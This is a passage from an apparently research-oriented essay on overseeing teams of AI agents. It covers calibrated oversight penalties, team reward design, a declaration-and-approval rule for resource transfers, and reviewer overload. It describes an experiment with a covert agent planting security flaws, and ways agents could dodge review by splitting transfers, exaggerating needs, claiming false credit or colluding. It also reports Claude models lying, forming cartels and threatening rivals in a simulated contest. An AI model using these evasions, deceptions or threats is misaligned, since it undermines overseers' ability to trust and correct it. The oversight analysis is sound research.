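Calibrated Collective Oversight controls how often an agent's choices cause harm over the long run, and it doesn't require the overseers to agree on the right choice. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start with an agent that proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default a₀. Each overseer i gives every action a score fᵢ, and each action receives the penalty

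Δ(a) = Σ |fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the agent's own rating and λ sets how strict the system is. After each decision, it updates the strictness:

λ → λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss the action caused, between 0 and 1; α is the average loss the people in charge will accept; and η is the size of the adjustment. The system becomes stricter after a harmful action and relaxes a little after a harmless one.

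Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after T decisions is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting strictness and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the default. With η = 0.3, λ₀ = 0 and an invented λ* of 3, the average could exceed the target by 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It assumes finite numbers of situations and actions, a default that never causes a loss, and at least one overseer that scores each alternative differently from the default. Somebody must also observe the losses.

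In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of coming from an agent secretly instructed to insert a security flaw. Ten overseers running Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, read each patch along with four random files from the project.

| Which patch the system chose | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
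|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough (the default) | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets, but at 5% it solved only about half as many issues as the system without oversight.

For A, the natural default is to keep its calls. The penalty counts any departure from that default, good or bad. An overseer who thinks the transfer raises the team's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 0.25 to the penalty, and so does an overseer who thinks a side project lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25. If ten overseers all think the transfer raises the chance to 0.75, the penalty is 2.5, and a system that rates the transfer 0.25 above the default permits it only if λ is below 0.1. The more helpful the overseers judge the transfer to be, the more the method discourages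 it. Overseers who scored only danger or rule-breaking would avoid most of this problem, because they would give the transfer almost the same score as the default.

Assuming a harmless default also hides what the team loses when A doesn't help. If A keeps its calls, the team fails half the time, but the method records no loss. If the loss included the team's failures, the default would no longer be safe and the guarantee wouldn't apply.

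### Rewarding a team on one noisy measure

Economics offers another way to look beyond the single agent, which is to change the size of the team. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models n identical agents that each choose an effort eᵢ. The system's designer sees only

y = Σ eᵢ + ε

where the random error ε has variance G(n)σ², and G grows faster than the team does. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus b times y, and dislikes risk. If v is the value of a unit of output, c the cost of effort and r the agent's dislike of risk, the best reward rate for a team of fixed size is

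b = v / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

A noisier measure therefore calls for weaker rewards. If the designer can also choose the team's size, they should respond to noise partly by making the team smaller, so the reward rate changes less. When G(n) = Anᵞ, the rate stays at v(γ − 1)/γ however noisy the measure is. With γ = 2, for example, quadrupling σ² halves the best team size and leaves the reward rate at v/2. Ray then adds a supervisor that can reduce the noise at a cost, and finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

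This model can't represent A's sacrifice, because the agents' efforts add up and A can't make B more productive by giving something away. Ray states that the results also hold when agents' efforts complement one another, but even then an agent chooses only how hard to work, not whether to help a teammate at its own expense. The model also assumes that agents dislike risk, which may not be true of language models. Based on the model, a developer who finds that a team reward carries too little information about A could split a swarm of 300 into smaller teams and reward each on its own result, which may be better than bringing back local scores.

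### A declaration rule

An overseer could combine parts of these methods into a rule that lets A make its transfer openly. None of the works discussed here proposes the whole rule.

1. Before acting, A records what it will give up, how much it expects its own score to fall, how much it expects the team to gain, and why.
2. Someone entitled to decide approves or refuses the transfer, either case by case or through a standing rule.
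3. One cap limits how much each agent can give away, and another limits the total for the team.
4. Afterwards, the overseer checks a sample of transfers to see whether the resource arrived, whether the recipient used it, and whether the agent had grounds for its forecast.

If the transfer was authorised, the overseer judges A's answer by what A could have done with its remaining ten calls.

Several works each contain a version of one part. Lyu and colleagues fix the success criteria before the work begins, although the parent writes them, not the agent doing the work. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain its action before the overseer approves it. Reid and colleagues describe approval checkpoints in the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. Overman and Bayati's method could tighten the caps after harmful transfers and relax them after harmless ones.

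A would declare the 40 calls, an expected loss of 0.6 for itself and an expected gain of 0.25 for the team, and explain that B has run out of calls on the more important question. An orchestrator less confident in B could set q to one half, expect a team gain of 0.075, and still approve.

The final check shouldn't depend only on whether the team succeeded, because good transfers sometimes fail and rewarding A for success would bring back the incentives that MONA removes. Approval also has to come from outside the group that benefits. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents stated what they would risk and waited for permission, but they got it from their peers.

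Waiting for approval can erase the gain from a transfer. If each minute of waiting lowered the gain by 0.01, A's transfer would be worthless after 25 minutes. A standing rule avoids the wait for small transfers. Approval for large ones should expire, because B's tool might break before the transfer happens. Late checks also cause a problem if the overseer uses them to adjust the caps. Overman and Bayati show that when news of a loss can arrive up to D decisions late, the limit on the average loss over T decisions rises by D/T. With a delay of 50 decisions, this adds 16.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 1.7 points after 3,000.

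**Overload.** Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that reviewers have to check:

share ≥ (target − p) / ((1 − p)c)

Here p is the share of outputs that are good without review, and c is the share of bad ones that a reviewer catches and corrects. In Azevedo's example, p is 55%, c is 65% and the target is for 80% of outputs to be good, so reviewers have to check at least 85% of them. If 300 subagents each proposed ten transfers, that would mean checking about 2,560 transfers. If the agents were right 75% of the time, checking about 920 would be enough. Agents that were right 55% of the time could not reach a 90% target, because checking every output would raise the share of good ones only to 84%.

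The rule therefore works best for the agents that need it least. An approver that can't keep up with requests will have to refuse transfers it hasn't read, blocking good sacrifices along with bad ones. A generous standing rule would shorten the queue, but if 300 agents each gave away 20 calls under it, 6,000 calls would move without review, which is why the team's total needs a cap.

Good approvers can also make agents look better than they are, which Azevedo calls "masking". In the example, 80% of outputs are good after review, although the agents alone got only 55% right. Before loosening the rule, an overseer should look at the agents' original declarations.

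**False declarations.** A could exaggerate B's need or the gain it expects. One failed task wouldn't reveal this, but a long record might. If A predicts a 75% chance of success in each of 100 declarations, about 75 of those tasks should succeed. If only 50 do, that is almost six standard errors too low, assuming the tasks are independent. A's forecasts would then be wrong, though A may have made them honestly.

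An agent might also split a transfer of 40 calls into two of 20 to avoid review, so the cap has to apply to a running total. B could run 40 pointless searches to make A's claim look true, and an overseer who only counted searches would miss this. Random audits with penalties, as in the audit game, would deter some of these lies. The hardest case is an agent that declares nothing, because software can block an undeclared transfer of calls but can't stop an agent from putting less work into its own question.

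### What to reward in training

Developers also have to decide what to reward before such a rule is used. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that every way of training agents together has its own hazards. Developers face a dilemma because of two of those hazards and the conflict between scoring each agent on its own task and having it sacrifice that task for the team.

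| What A's reward measures | Change in A's reward from the transfer | What A may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | −0.60 | To keep its calls when a teammate needs them |
| The team's result | +0.25 | To do what any group asks of it |
| Its measured contribution (difference reward) | +0.25 | To claim credit for the work of others |

Anderson argues that team rewards can go wrong if they teach agents to defer to a group, but doesn't discuss the local reward. Agents that readily drop their own task for one the group assigns make large-scale collusion more likely, and OpenAI's subagent training may produce such agents. Team training with tight limits on text and turns also favours terse messages, which overseers may find harder to read.

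Rewarding agents for their contributions makes each agent's success depend on how it compares with its teammates. Anderson expects this to encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. Agents might also hide their work so that others can't take credit for it, for example in automated research where every agent can see the others' changes.

Training agents to compete wouldn't avoid the problem. Claude models in a simulated business contest lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals after Anthropic introduced training to make them resist hostile agents. Anderson adds that using another model as a grader won't fix this, because agents will learn subtler versions of whatever earns a high reward. The argument is based on incidents and reasoning about incentives, and no experiment has compared the three rewards in the table.

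One reply is to mix rewards. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines a team reward with a local one in fixed proportions. In one version, the local part checks only that the agent's action has a valid format, so A would lose nothing there by giving away its calls. If the local part measured A's answer and had weight w, the transfer would raise A's reward only when

0.25(1 − w) > 0.60w

which means w < 0.29. For a transfer that raised the team's chance by only 0.025, w would have to be below 0.04. Mixing therefore makes large, useful sacrifices worthwhile for A, but does nothing about deference to the wrong group.

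False claims matter less if credit doesn't depend on what agents say about themselves. *COSAC* (2026) estimates each agent's credit from the answers the team's members chose. On ten science questions, with a reward for agreeing on the correct answer, its teams learned faster than those trained with another method, MA-GRPO. Their average score over training was 0.721 against 0.663, and their final reward was 0.910 against 0.838. With a different reward, MA-GRPO finished slightly ahead. An agent can't raise this kind of credit by boasting, but in a longer task it might make itself look more important by withholding a fact until it could use the fact itself.

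Debate training partly answers the objection about graders. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge stayed reliable because a critic kept learning to expose the solver's tricks. Using a critic that didn't learn gave no better results than using none, which supports Anderson's point that simply adding a grader isn't enough.

The hazards may also come from particular kinds of training that developers can change. Anderson notes that Anthropic blamed the cartels and threats partly on training for business tasks, and that both disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

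Developers could also reward agents for checking whether a requester has authority. They could have an orchestrator with authority and a peer without it each ask A for 40 calls, and reward A for helping the orchestrator and refusing the peer. MONA-style approval would have a similar effect, because A would get no reward for following the group's wishes unless the overseer agreed. Neither idea has been tested on agents that sacrifice their own task, and an agent might learn to recognise the wording of the training examples instead of checking for authority.
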